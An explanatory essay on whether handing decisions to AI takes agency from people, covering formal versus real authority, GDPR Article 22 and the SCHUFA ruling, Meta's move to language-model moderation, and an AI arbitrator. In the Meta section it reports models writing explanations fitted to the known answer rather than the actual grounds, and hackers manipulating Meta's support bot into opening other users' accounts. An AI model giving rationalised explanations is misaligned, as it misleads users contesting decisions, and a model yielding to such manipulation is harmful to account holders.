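# Whether handing judgement and decisions to AI takes agency away from people

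## What handing over a decision means

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people. Software removes posts from social networks, ranks job applicants, flags workers for dismissal, scores people by how dangerous they seem, drafts arbitration awards and proposes targets to armed forces. People used to do this work, and in many of these settings a person still approves the decision. Critics and defenders disagree about how much that approval matters, and about whether the people affected lose anything when the approval is a formality but the outcome is good.

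The problem is older than computers. Ministers sign papers that civil servants wrote, and company boards approve accounts they have not checked. Economists and lawyers had therefore thought about handed-over decisions well before AI, and much of what they worked out applies to it.

Agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons and thereby make a difference to what happens. A clerk who clicks "approve" on files she has no time to read falls short of this because the reasons behind the outcome are not hers. So does a citizen who writes a careful letter that nobody opens, because the letter makes no difference. Judgement is deciding a particular case by weighing what is at stake in it, where no rule settles the answer. Deciding how much a six-year gap in an applicant's career should count against her takes a good deal of judgement, while checking that she holds a driving licence takes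 none. Delegation is giving another person or a machine the task of deciding while keeping the right to take it back.

### Three kinds of handover

A machine may act alone, so that its output takes effect unless somebody steps in afterwards. It may instead recommend, in which case a human reviewer must approve the output, or may reverse it, before it takes effect. The usual measure of what reviewers do is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that they reverse. A machine may also select what a person sees and leave that person free to choose among what remains.

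Selection is the easiest of these to overlook. An article in Chief Talent Officer, a trade publication for personnel managers, describes a hypothetical vacancy that draws 600 applicants. A screening tool ranks them, marks 450 as weak matches and removes them from the hiring manager's queue. She reads the other 150 applications, interviews eight people and makes an offer. She chooses freely among the 150 and may judge them very well. But if the tool is wrong about one in ten of the people it removes, 45 suitable applicants are lost, more than five times as many as she interviews. She cannot reverse those errors because she never sees the applications, and an override rate calculated from her queue would not include them. The tool that filters applications for the manager therefore makes the final decision about the 450 people it removes.

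A tool seldom gains such power in one step. An article in Chief Talent Officer describes a typical path. The tool first summarises CVs, then ranks them. A recruiter with too many applications sets a cutoff to see only the top quarter, and later the cutoff starts to trigger rejection emails. Nobody ever approves a transfer of authority. The example is hypothetical, but the article also cites a 2022 survey by SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, in which 64 percent of respondents said that their tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants.

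The point also applies outside hiring. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur draws on experience of building software in government, where legal guidance bars officials from delegating decisions to AI. Governments consult the public on proposed laws and sometimes receive more replies than staff can comfortably read. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read, write and follow instructions, can sort the replies by theme before ministers decide. But choosing which themes matter in a reply is already an interpretation. Several interpretations may be defensible, and the one that reaches the minister limits which policies look reasonable. Benjosaur makes two concessions. Automating a step that involves no judgement, such as forwarding every report of a certain type to a certain address, takes no agency from the people who handle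 the reports afterwards. Nor does a different final policy prove that agency was lost, since two teams of civil servants would also have summarised the replies differently, so the comparison should cover the whole range of outcomes with and without AI.

An essay on military AI in E-International Relations (2022) similarly concludes, from the way armies plan, that a system built into the decision process shapes the result even when an officer makes the final call. Under American doctrine, staffs anticipate "decision points" during planning, and commanders usually choose at those points from courses of action their staffs have already listed. The decision therefore depends on the planning process as well as on the commander.

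Secretaries, junior recruiters and staff officers have always filtered what reaches their superiors. Whether the person making the final decision has lost control depends on how much she knows about what the filter does, not just on whether there is one. Economists have a model for this.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over which decision is made, whoever holds that right. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely influence, and the board in turn often approves executives' proposals with little scrutiny.

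Their model has a superior and a subordinate, who can carry out one project from a list or none at all. The projects look alike at first, and each person would find at least one of them so bad that neither would choose at random. Both investigate. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. The superior holds the formal right to choose. If she knows the facts, she takes the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows them, she accepts his proposal, because on average it benefits her somewhat and a random choice could be a disaster. If neither knows them, no project goes ahead.

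Suppose a busy superior has a 10 percent chance of being informed (E = 0.1) and her subordinate has a 90 percent chance (e = 0.9). She decides in 10 percent of cases. He decides when he is informed and she is not, which is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent of cases. In the remaining 9 percent, neither is informed and nothing happens. The table also shows what would change if she gave him the formal right to decide.

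| Who knows the facts | Share of cases | She holds the right | He holds the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | Her choice | His choice |
| Only the superior | 1% | Her choice | Her suggestion, which he adopts |
| Only the subordinate | 81% | His proposal | His choice |
| Neither | 9% | No project | No project |

The two right-hand columns differ in substance only in the top row. With these numbers, the right to overrule can affect the outcome in at most 9 percent of cases, and in fewer if the two parties sometimes want the same thing. A rule that "a human makes the final decision" guarantees the formal right but does not specify E.

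The superior is not being lazy or foolish. Let B be her gain from her favourite project and let α, a number above 0 and up to 1, be the fraction of B that she can expect when the subordinate gets his favourite instead. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost to her of investigating. If α is 0.5, the first two terms come to 0.1B + 0.405B, or about half of B. Without the subordinate's proposals she would get 0.1B. Accepting them multiplies her gross return by five, even though his interests match hers only loosely.

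The supervisor will investigate until the benefit of a little more effort equals the added burden, which Aghion and Tirole write as (1 − αe)B = g′(E). The benefit, on the left side, shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher e) or more closely aligned with her (higher α). With α at 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the value of extra checking from 0.55B to 0.19B. So a more reliable assistant gives its supervisor a sound reason to check less, even without psychological habits such as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

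An overloaded superior, with many subordinates or many files, has less time for each. Learning more about any one of them becomes harder, so she settles for a lower E. A reviewer who must clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Urgency lowers E more directly, because a deadline can arrive before she has learned anything useful. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept what is in front of them if they only became involved when the documents arrived. Organisations often buy AI because they have too many cases or too little time, and those are the conditions in which the formal right to decide is worth least.

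Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, and part of their analysis does not apply to machines. In their model, one benefit of rarely interfering with subordinates is that they have more reason to investigate, so e rises. Screening software does not work harder when its supervisor leaves it alone. The part of the model about information does apply, with α depending on what the system's makers and owners have set it to pursue. Selection is a bigger problem here than in the model, where an informed superior knows about every project on the list. However long the hiring manager studies her 150 files, she learns nothing about the 450 applicants the software discarded, so her E for them is zero unless the software lets her search the discarded pool.

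One variant of the model, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, fits machines that act alone. The subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and the superior may stop him later, at some loss to herself. She therefore steps in only when the loss from his choice is greater than the loss from undoing it, and tolerates smaller mistakes. Similarly, a person might let a wrong parking fine stand because an appeal would take an afternoon.

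### Article 22 and the credit score

European law contains the same gap between the right to decide and control over the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanatory recital gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

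The difficulty is the word "solely". Read literally, it lets an organisation avoid the article by placing an employee at the end of the process, whatever that employee knows or does.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that sells banks a score estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender had refused credit to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what it held on her. It gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

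In Aghion and Tirole's terms, SCHUFA argued that the banks had formal authority, but the CJEU looked at real authority. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that when a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision covered by Article 22. The judges worried that otherwise the scoring company would owe the applicant no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one, because it generally does not know how the score is produced. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it.

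Boardman, a data-protection lawyer at Bird & Bird, concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender. But a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding that refusals followed it almost automatically. The court set no percentage for this. A bank that departs from the score in a third of cases might fall outside the ruling, and somebody has to establish how often it does so. The reasoning does seem to apply to the 450 job applicants, since no person reviewed their removal.

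Article 22 still stood unamended in late November 2026, though a proposal to change it was under negotiation. The European Commission had put forward the proposal on 19 November 2025 in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian labour interests, read the proposal as a move away from the general ban that would make automated decisions easier. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected in particular to changes in the test of when such a decision is "necessary" for a contract. Both groups opposed the change, so their descriptions may be slanted. By March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus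 draft report* (2026) reported that a draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text.

The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists the planned changes to the GDPR and includes none to Article 22. That matches the March draft, but a short summary is weak evidence about a long legal text. *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, says that as of 24 November negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position.

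### Whether delegation extends agency or moves it

People who welcome these systems can argue that delegating is itself an exercise of agency, since people delegate for their own reasons and can achieve more that way than they could alone. Reading 600 applications at ten minutes each takes 100 hours, and a manager who hands over the first sift can spend those hours on things she cares about more. The blogger benjosaur gives the example of someone with a poor memory who puts a friend's birthday in a calendar and sends good wishes when the reminder appears. Few people would say that the calendar remembered the friend. If he programs the calendar to add "You should message her," the reminder looks more like an order, but he wrote it, so the agency remains with his earlier self. On this view, a person who chooses the task, understands roughly what the machine will do and can stop it has lost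 no agency, and forbidding him to delegate would restrict it.

The opposing view is that control moves to the machine, or to whoever owns and configures it. In SCHUFA's case, control went to the owner. The formula had no aims of its own, and employees of a private company chose its factors and weights, which the company kept secret from the people it scored. A firm that buys hiring software may likewise use a cutoff that the vendor set as a default. It makes more sense to say that control has gone to the machine when a system works out its own grounds for a decision in a way that neither vendor nor buyer can follow. Defenders of this view add that the transfer is hard to notice, because at each stage somebody can say that the step just automated was routine and that the real decision comes later.

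Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whose agency is being discussed. The calendar's owner delegates his own task and bears the result, while the hiring manager delegates a decision about other people. Delegating may let her do more, but the 450 people lose the chance to make their case to anyone. People still disagree about whether the delegator keeps control. Delegation includes the right to take the task back, but if nobody has the knowledge, time or staff to exercise that right, the delegator has only formal authority.

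If control does move, that might matter for several separate reasons. One is that the results may be worse, with more errors or errors that fall on different people. We can test this by comparing them with the results of human decisions, which are often poor, and the objection fails wherever the machine does better. Another is that nobody may be answerable. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because nobody had enough control or knowledge. OQ came close to a legal version of this gap when the company that knew how the score worked pointed to the lender, which did not know. A further reason is that nobody may care what happens to the person whose case is being decided. On this objection, a machine has no stake in what happens to that person, and making it more accurate would not give it one.

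Finally, handing over a decision may leave nobody who can refuse to carry it out. Aghion and Tirole remark that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. An employer who needs people to carry out an order has to consider that some of them may refuse. Software mostly refuses only what its makers or owners have set it to refuse. A company that replaces a hundred clerks with one system therefore loses a hundred people who might have said no, and its management gains control.

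## Content moderation at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing many of its human content moderators with software. Content moderators check what people post against the platform's rules and remove or hide whatever breaks them. Users produced hundreds of billions of items in the third quarter of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed under 1 percent of all items, and wrongly removed under 0.1 percent. There could therefore be almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

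Meta handles so much content that software has done much of the moderation for years. The change Meta announced in March 2026 affects the cases that software used to pass to people.

### A post's route before the change

Meta (2022) described the older process. When someone uploads a photo or a comment, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) estimates how likely it is to be, say, hate speech or graphic violence. Based on that estimate, a separate program may delete the post, show it to fewer people, or send it to human reviewers. The software also acts on posts that closely match something that already broke the rules, so it can deal with the same viral image millions of times.

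Human reviewers made the final call on posts the classifier could not label with confidence, and the classifier learned from their decisions. Some reviewers worked for outside firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Users could appeal a removal, and human reviewers ruled on at least some appeals. But if the software removed a harmless post with high confidence, no person would normally look at it unless the user appealed.

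The classifiers had trouble with small differences in meaning. Meta gave the example of an image with a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that image, and a third version in which two changed words make the headline true. People easily tell them apart. Software may miss the screenshot, and stricter software that catches it may also remove the corrected version.

### How a language model applies a written policy

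Older classifiers learn only from labelled posts, whereas a large language model can also be given the rule as text. Liu, Lu and colleagues tested this approach at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025). The model receives an instruction, the policy and the post in one prompt, along with details such as the account's stated country and number of followers. It works through the policy step by step and produces a verdict with a probability. The post counts as a violation if the probability reaches a cutoff that staff choose. A lower cutoff catches more violations but also leads to more wrongful removals.

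The policy text cannot settle every case, such as whether a journalist's neutral description of a terrorist group breaks a rule against praising such groups. Models learn how to answer such questions from past human decisions. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Meta's training material included human reviewers' rulings on appeals. Developers can also put past decisions directly into the prompt. In one experiment in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the model received ten labelled examples of each kind of violation and ten harmless posts for contrast. The reviewers' judgement stays in use after they have left, but it becomes outdated, and someone still has to decide the first cases when new slang appears or a war breaks out.

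That someone can be a small group. Liu and colleagues write that expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and gets higher scores for better ones. Their models trained on a few hundred expert labels often matched models trained to imitate tens of thousands. They tested small models on three of Meta's tasks, so the result may not hold for the systems Meta now runs.

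The experiments' results also depended heavily on procedure. In one task, with the cutoff set so that nine in ten flagged items were true violations, the model found only 5 percent of all violations. It found 59 percent when it had to give a first verdict, answer narrower questions about the post and then decide again.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded models only for correct verdicts, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that had first learned by imitation kept writing orderly explanations, but often fitted them to the known answer without support from the policy. Scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict helped. Even so, a user contesting a removal cannot assume that a fluent explanation gives the actual grounds for it, and refuting the explanation might not change the verdict.

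### The change of March 2026

Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), updated on 19 March, said the company would move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all tests. People would still write the rules, train and check the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta made no such promise about appeals over individual posts.

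| Stage | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| First check of a post | Mostly software | Software, with a growing role for language models |
| Cases sent for review | Human reviewers | Language models for about half by mid-2026, and fewer people |
| Appeal over a removed post | Human reviewers in at least some cases | Users can still appeal, but Meta has not promised a human decision |
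| Appeal over a disabled account | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Writing rules and testing systems | Meta's staff | Meta's staff |

The rollout then went faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review work and would take over about 90 percent by the end of the year. Summaries of the report differ on when the models reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives half as the share in June 2026. The later date fits Meta's own documents better, because in December 2025 the company was still testing the newer models and described the transition as yet to come. Some replacement may have begun in 2025, but it is safer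 to say that the models had reached half by the middle of 2026.

The summaries also disagree about the target. Hutchinson applies the 90 percent to content review in general, but heise online and The Decoder limit it to certain types of content, and The Decoder says "above 90 percent". According to heise online, the half refers only to requests for human review, so it leaves out posts that older software removed without human review.

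Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

### The reviewers' working conditions

Apart from cost and accuracy, one argument for handing moderation to AI is that it could spare people from looking at traumatic material all day. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, notes that Meta outsourced some of this work to Kenya, where its contractor Sama paid workers very little to review extremely disturbing content. Critics called the firm a sweatshop. Former moderators have also sued Facebook, alleging that the work gave them post-traumatic stress disorder.

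If a machine can recognise a video of a killing, a moderator seems to gain little by having to watch it. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to technology. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also count sparing reviewers from such material among the possible benefits.

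Contractors who no longer have to view the material may also lose their income. According to heise online, the first to lose work are firms whose contracts Meta does not renew. Some exposure will also remain, because people must still label difficult examples, check the models' work and handle reports to the police, which often concern the worst cases. Such material could make up a larger share of the work for a smaller group of people. The benefit to those who stay depends on how Meta divides the remaining work and what care it gives them.

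### What Meta's accuracy figures cover

In March, Meta said that its new systems had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and that they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. It later said that, on average, the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more actual violations. The 60 percent figure covers only adult sexual solicitation, so the lower average does not show that the systems got worse.

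Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the 13 and 10 percent figures come from internal Meta tests that have not been independently checked, and that Meta has not explained how it ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. These details could change what the figures mean. "Mistakes" might include only wrongful removals, or also missed violations. The humans in the comparison might be contractors with only seconds to review each post, or specialists with unlimited time. Meta says it compares new systems with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but it has not said whether the 13 percent figure refers to those reviewers.

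In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Meta's policy makers labelled a few hundred examples to set the standard for what counted as correct. If the company's later tests worked in the same way, "fewer mistakes" means closer agreement with Meta's own reading of its rules. A system can score well on that measure and still enforce a bad rule. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026), for example, describes a complaint by the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh and a researcher at Utrecht University that Meta applies its policy on dangerous organisations too broadly to journalists and activists. Enforcing a broad reading more consistently would make that problem worse.

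In March the Oversight Board's co-chairs urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. The Board had earlier called for continual tests of how automated systems treat the users most at risk, in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

Meta publishes one accuracy figure for its removals as a whole, which it calls precision. It samples posts it has acted on, labels each as a true violation or not, and calculates the share of actions that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from somewhat under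 13 percent to about 8 percent while the use of language models spread.

These figures are evidence against the idea that overall accuracy has collapsed, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the models. As Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* observed in December 2025, a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes, and Meta had cut back its enforcement that year. Precision may also rise if the company stops making doubtful removals and continues making obvious ones.

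A global average can also hide a local failure. If 1 percent of all removals are in one language and precision in that language falls from 91 to 45 percent, global precision would drop by less than half a percentage point.

To track violations that stay up, which precision does not count, Meta estimates how common violating material is on the platform. It credits language models with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced that AI would also start to help with these estimates and that the next reports would reflect this, so part of the fall could come from the change in method.

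### When fewer mistakes per decision means more mistakes

Even if the 13 percent figure is right, users may face more wrongful removals than before. For example, if human reviewers check 1 million harmless posts a month and wrongly remove 5 percent of them, they remove 50,000. A model that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes would remove 4.35 percent, or 43,500. But automated checks are cheap, so the company might check 2 million such posts. The model would then wrongly remove 87,000, or 74 percent more than the reviewers did. Checking about 15 percent more posts would be enough to cancel the gain, because 1 divided by 0.87 is about 1.15.

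The wider check would presumably also catch more real violations, and the company could reasonably think the tradeoff worthwhile. But 37,000 more people would have good grounds for an appeal, and the company would have fewer staff to review those appeals.

Even at the same error rate, a model's mistakes may also affect different people than human reviewers' mistakes do. Suppose 20 harmless slang expressions each appear in 1,000 posts. Human reviewers who err at random on 5 percent of posts would remove 50 posts for each expression, or 1,000 in total. A model might classify 19 of the expressions correctly and mistake the last one for a threat. It would also remove 1,000 posts, but all of them would come from people who use that expression. A second human reviewer would probably reverse most of the random errors, while a second run of the same model would probably repeat its mistake.

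Liu and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They ran a small model, not yet trained for the task, six times on each of 677 examples. It was wrong every time on 76 examples, and its answers varied on 61. Asking the model again would therefore have exposed fewer than half of these 137 cases.

Uniform behaviour also makes mistakes easier to correct. Once Meta's staff notice that a model misreads an expression, they can fix the error everywhere, whereas thousands of human reviewers would each have to learn the correct reading. The risk is that the model repeats the error everywhere until someone notices. Meta reported that, for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, a single bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

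### What employees and users report

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who said that the systems often misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay. They described "skeleton teams" and said that users now find it harder to reach anyone who can reverse a decision. One employee called human reviewers essential for nuanced decisions, but this claim is about accuracy and doesn't address whether a reviewer's sympathy has value in itself. Some suggested that opaque systems can make contentious decisions harder to see. Second-hand summaries disagree about the size of the staff cuts. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae reports that some have shrunk to a half or a third.

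The employees spoke anonymously and have reason to dislike the change, since their colleagues are losing their jobs, but they are also among the few people who can see how it works from inside. Their account is consistent with what insiders told the Financial Times in June. Those insiders complained that the rollout was hasty, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that there were too few measures of performance.

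Figures from Repro Uncensored, a campaign group that collects reports of online censorship, also seem to support this. Infobae's breakdown lists 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first six months of 2026, almost two and a half times the 210 account takedowns reported for all of 2025. Press reports widely gave the 2026 figure as 657 takedowns on Meta's platforms, but that number covers incidents on all platforms, in 44 countries.

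But these are only the cases that one organisation could document, so they do not give an error rate. The count can rise because Meta makes more mistakes, because more people have heard of the organisation, or because elections and conflicts lead to more disputed posts. A case on the list also does not prove that the removal was wrong or that AI caused it.

Meta replied to the Guardian that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are "baseless". It cited the 13 and 10 percent figures and said that users can appeal mistakes. It also rejected the earlier criticism that it measured performance too little. The reply and the complaints could both be partly right, because a lower average error rate can still mean more errors in total and worse results in some languages.

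### Appeals and the Digital Services Act

Much therefore depends on whether appeals work. Repro Uncensored documented a reply in only 98 of the 296 cases where an appeal was reported, and Infobae notes that nobody knows whether a person wrote those replies. Appeals already worked poorly before Meta began using the language models. According to Hamit, Meta left unanswered nearly half of the 2,828 appeals that 7amleh submitted for users between 2021 and 2025. Monitor's *Uporabniki Instagrama lažno obtoženi otroške zlorabe*, a Slovenian summary of BBC reporting from 2025, describes two British men whom Instagram wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. They received only generic replies until the BBC took up their cases. Meta then quickly restored their accounts and apologised.

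Users can ask Meta's AI support assistant why a post was removed and how to appeal, and can reset their passwords through it. Hutchinson reports that hackers manipulated Meta's support bot to get into other people's Instagram accounts, affecting about 20,000. In June 2026 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta explain more clearly why it disables accounts and make appeals more effective, with human review in difficult cases.

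European Union law already requires some human involvement. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms, gives users at least six months to complain free of charge about a removal or suspension. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The original removal can still be fully automatic, but the platform must give the user reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision.

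"Solely" leaves the same loophole here as in Article 22 of the GDPR, since automation bias or lack of time may keep the employee from ever disagreeing with the model. "Supervision" may not require staff to look at each post afresh. But the Act also requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision. Meta (2025) covers Facebook from January to June 2025, before the change. In later reports, a fall in the reversal rate could mean that the models make fewer mistakes or that the people who hear complaints no longer correct them. Somebody outside Meta would have to re-examine a sample of the rejected complaints to tell which.

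Inside Meta, the change shifts control from contract reviewers to the staff who write the policy text, select the past decisions from which the language model learns and set the cutoff. Reviewers had no formal authority over the rules, but they had to interpret the vague ones, which they never applied quite as intended. This gave them some authority over what stayed online. The staff who now hold that authority cannot fully predict how the model will classify a new kind of post, but they can change its instructions for billions of posts without retraining any reviewers. Users have no say in these choices, and outside the EU, Meta does not assure them that a person will decide an appeal over a single post.

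## Settling disputes with an AI arbitrator or judge

In arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit, two parties agree in advance to be bound by the decision of a neutral person, the arbitrator. This decision is called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, runs arbitrations in the United States, and its international division, the ICDR, runs them in other countries. On 3 November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that its "AI arbitrator" was available. The software drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses.

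Here both sides must agree to let an AI settle their dispute, so the people who will bear the result are the ones who choose to delegate the decision. Meta's users, by contrast, had no say in whether software would judge their posts.

### From claim to award

According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards from its own cases. Arbitrators and construction lawyers tested it and gave feedback. As at Meta, the software reuses the judgement of people who decided earlier cases.

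If either side declines the AI arbitrator, the dispute goes to a human arbitrator as usual. If both accept, the claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* The respondent has ten business days to answer and may pay another $2,500 to bring a counterclaim. The claimant's submission, the respondent's response and the claimant's reply then follow at ten-day intervals, along with each side's supporting exhibits and legal authorities.

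The software summarises the claims, the evidence and the law, and both parties check the summary and comment on it. The human arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then confirms the structure of the legal analysis, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The software then writes the analysis and a draft award, which can include damages, lawyers' fees and the costs of the arbitration. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before issuing the final award, and she is responsible for that award.

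Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra drainage work. The main contractor replies that the contract required written approval for it and that he never gave any. The subcontractor says his emails were the approval. If the summary leaves out the emails, she can point this out before anyone decides the case. In an ordinary arbitration, she might not learn that the arbitrator had overlooked them until she read the award.

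Bridget McCormack, who led the AAA at the launch, had seen this problem as chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court. Feiner writes in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that she reviewed complaints there that lower-court judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. Few courts let the parties check the judge's understanding before the ruling, so in this respect the new procedure gives them more influence than most courts do.

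But the summary also frames the dispute. The subcontractor may have a second argument, that the main contractor gave up the approval requirement when he paid for earlier extras without it. If the summary reduces this argument to half a line, the legal analysis may barely cover it, and she has to notice and object. Accounts differ on when the human arbitrator is appointed. According to National Law Review, the AAA assigns one before the software writes the summary. According to Mondaq, the appointment comes after the parties have commented, in which case the arbitrator gets a first impression of the case from the software.

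### What the reviewer has time to change

The arbitrator has full formal authority over the award, but her real authority depends on how much of the file she reads. She is better placed than a hiring manager who never sees the rejected applications, because she can check the draft against the parties' submissions and exhibits in the case record.

The AAA says that an experienced arbitrator trained to oversee the tool checks its output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. But, as Mondaq pointed out, the AAA had not published firm guidance on how closely she must review the submissions and the draft. The $2,500 fee may limit how much she can review. Assuming that half of it goes to the arbitrator and that her time costs $400 an hour, it pays for about three hours of her work. That could be plenty for a contract and a dozen emails, but it would not be enough to work through several hundred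 pages of invoices and site reports and form an independent view.

Early testing that the AAA cites suggests savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time, compared with traditional documents-only construction arbitrations. Some of the cost saving presumably comes from arbitrators working fewer hours, and it is hard to judge from these figures whether they still do enough. The override rate would be more informative, and a count of how often arbitrators change who wins or how much they get would be better still. Neither these figures nor the number of finished cases seems to be public.

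In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, New York lawyer Omer Er wants the person reviewing an AI's draft to be an active editor rather than a "passive endorser". He also expects an AI trained on past awards to carry over the biases of the arbitrators who wrote them, and thinks it may be biased against legal arguments that those awards do not contain. A reviewer who only checks whether a draft is logical would miss an argument that the software left out.

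The AAA plans to extend the system to other industries and to larger claims. In May 2026 Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) predicted that it would cover more types of dispute later that year, although the AAA considered the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. The AAA had also announced a Resolution Simulator, due in June, which would use the same AI reasoning to give one party a non-binding forecast of how its case would end. The simulator could affect more disputes than the arbitrator does. If it forecasts that the subcontractor will lose, she may never file her claim, and no human arbitrator would review the software's reasoning.

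Software that settles disputes without any reviewer is older than the AAA's AI arbitrator. Companies such as eBay and PayPal developed automated tools that resolve complaints without the direct involvement of employees (Coglianese, 2023, *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*). If a buyer complains that a parcel never arrived, a tracking record may settle the matter with little judgement. Deciding whether a string of emails amounts to written approval, however, requires interpretation. The older tools therefore took over less judgement, even though they removed more people from the process. They also belong to companies that write the rules of their own marketplaces, whereas the AAA is a third party to the disputes it administers.

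### The war-crimes appeal

Human and machine decisions might differ most in interpretation, and researchers have compared them directly. In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment with 31 US federal judges. They gave each judge one of four versions of a simulated appeal, based on a real case from the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The lower court's decision either agreed with precedent, the earlier rulings that courts normally follow, or conflicted with it. The defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal question. The versions were otherwise the same, so a difference in the judges' decisions would point to the factor that had changed.

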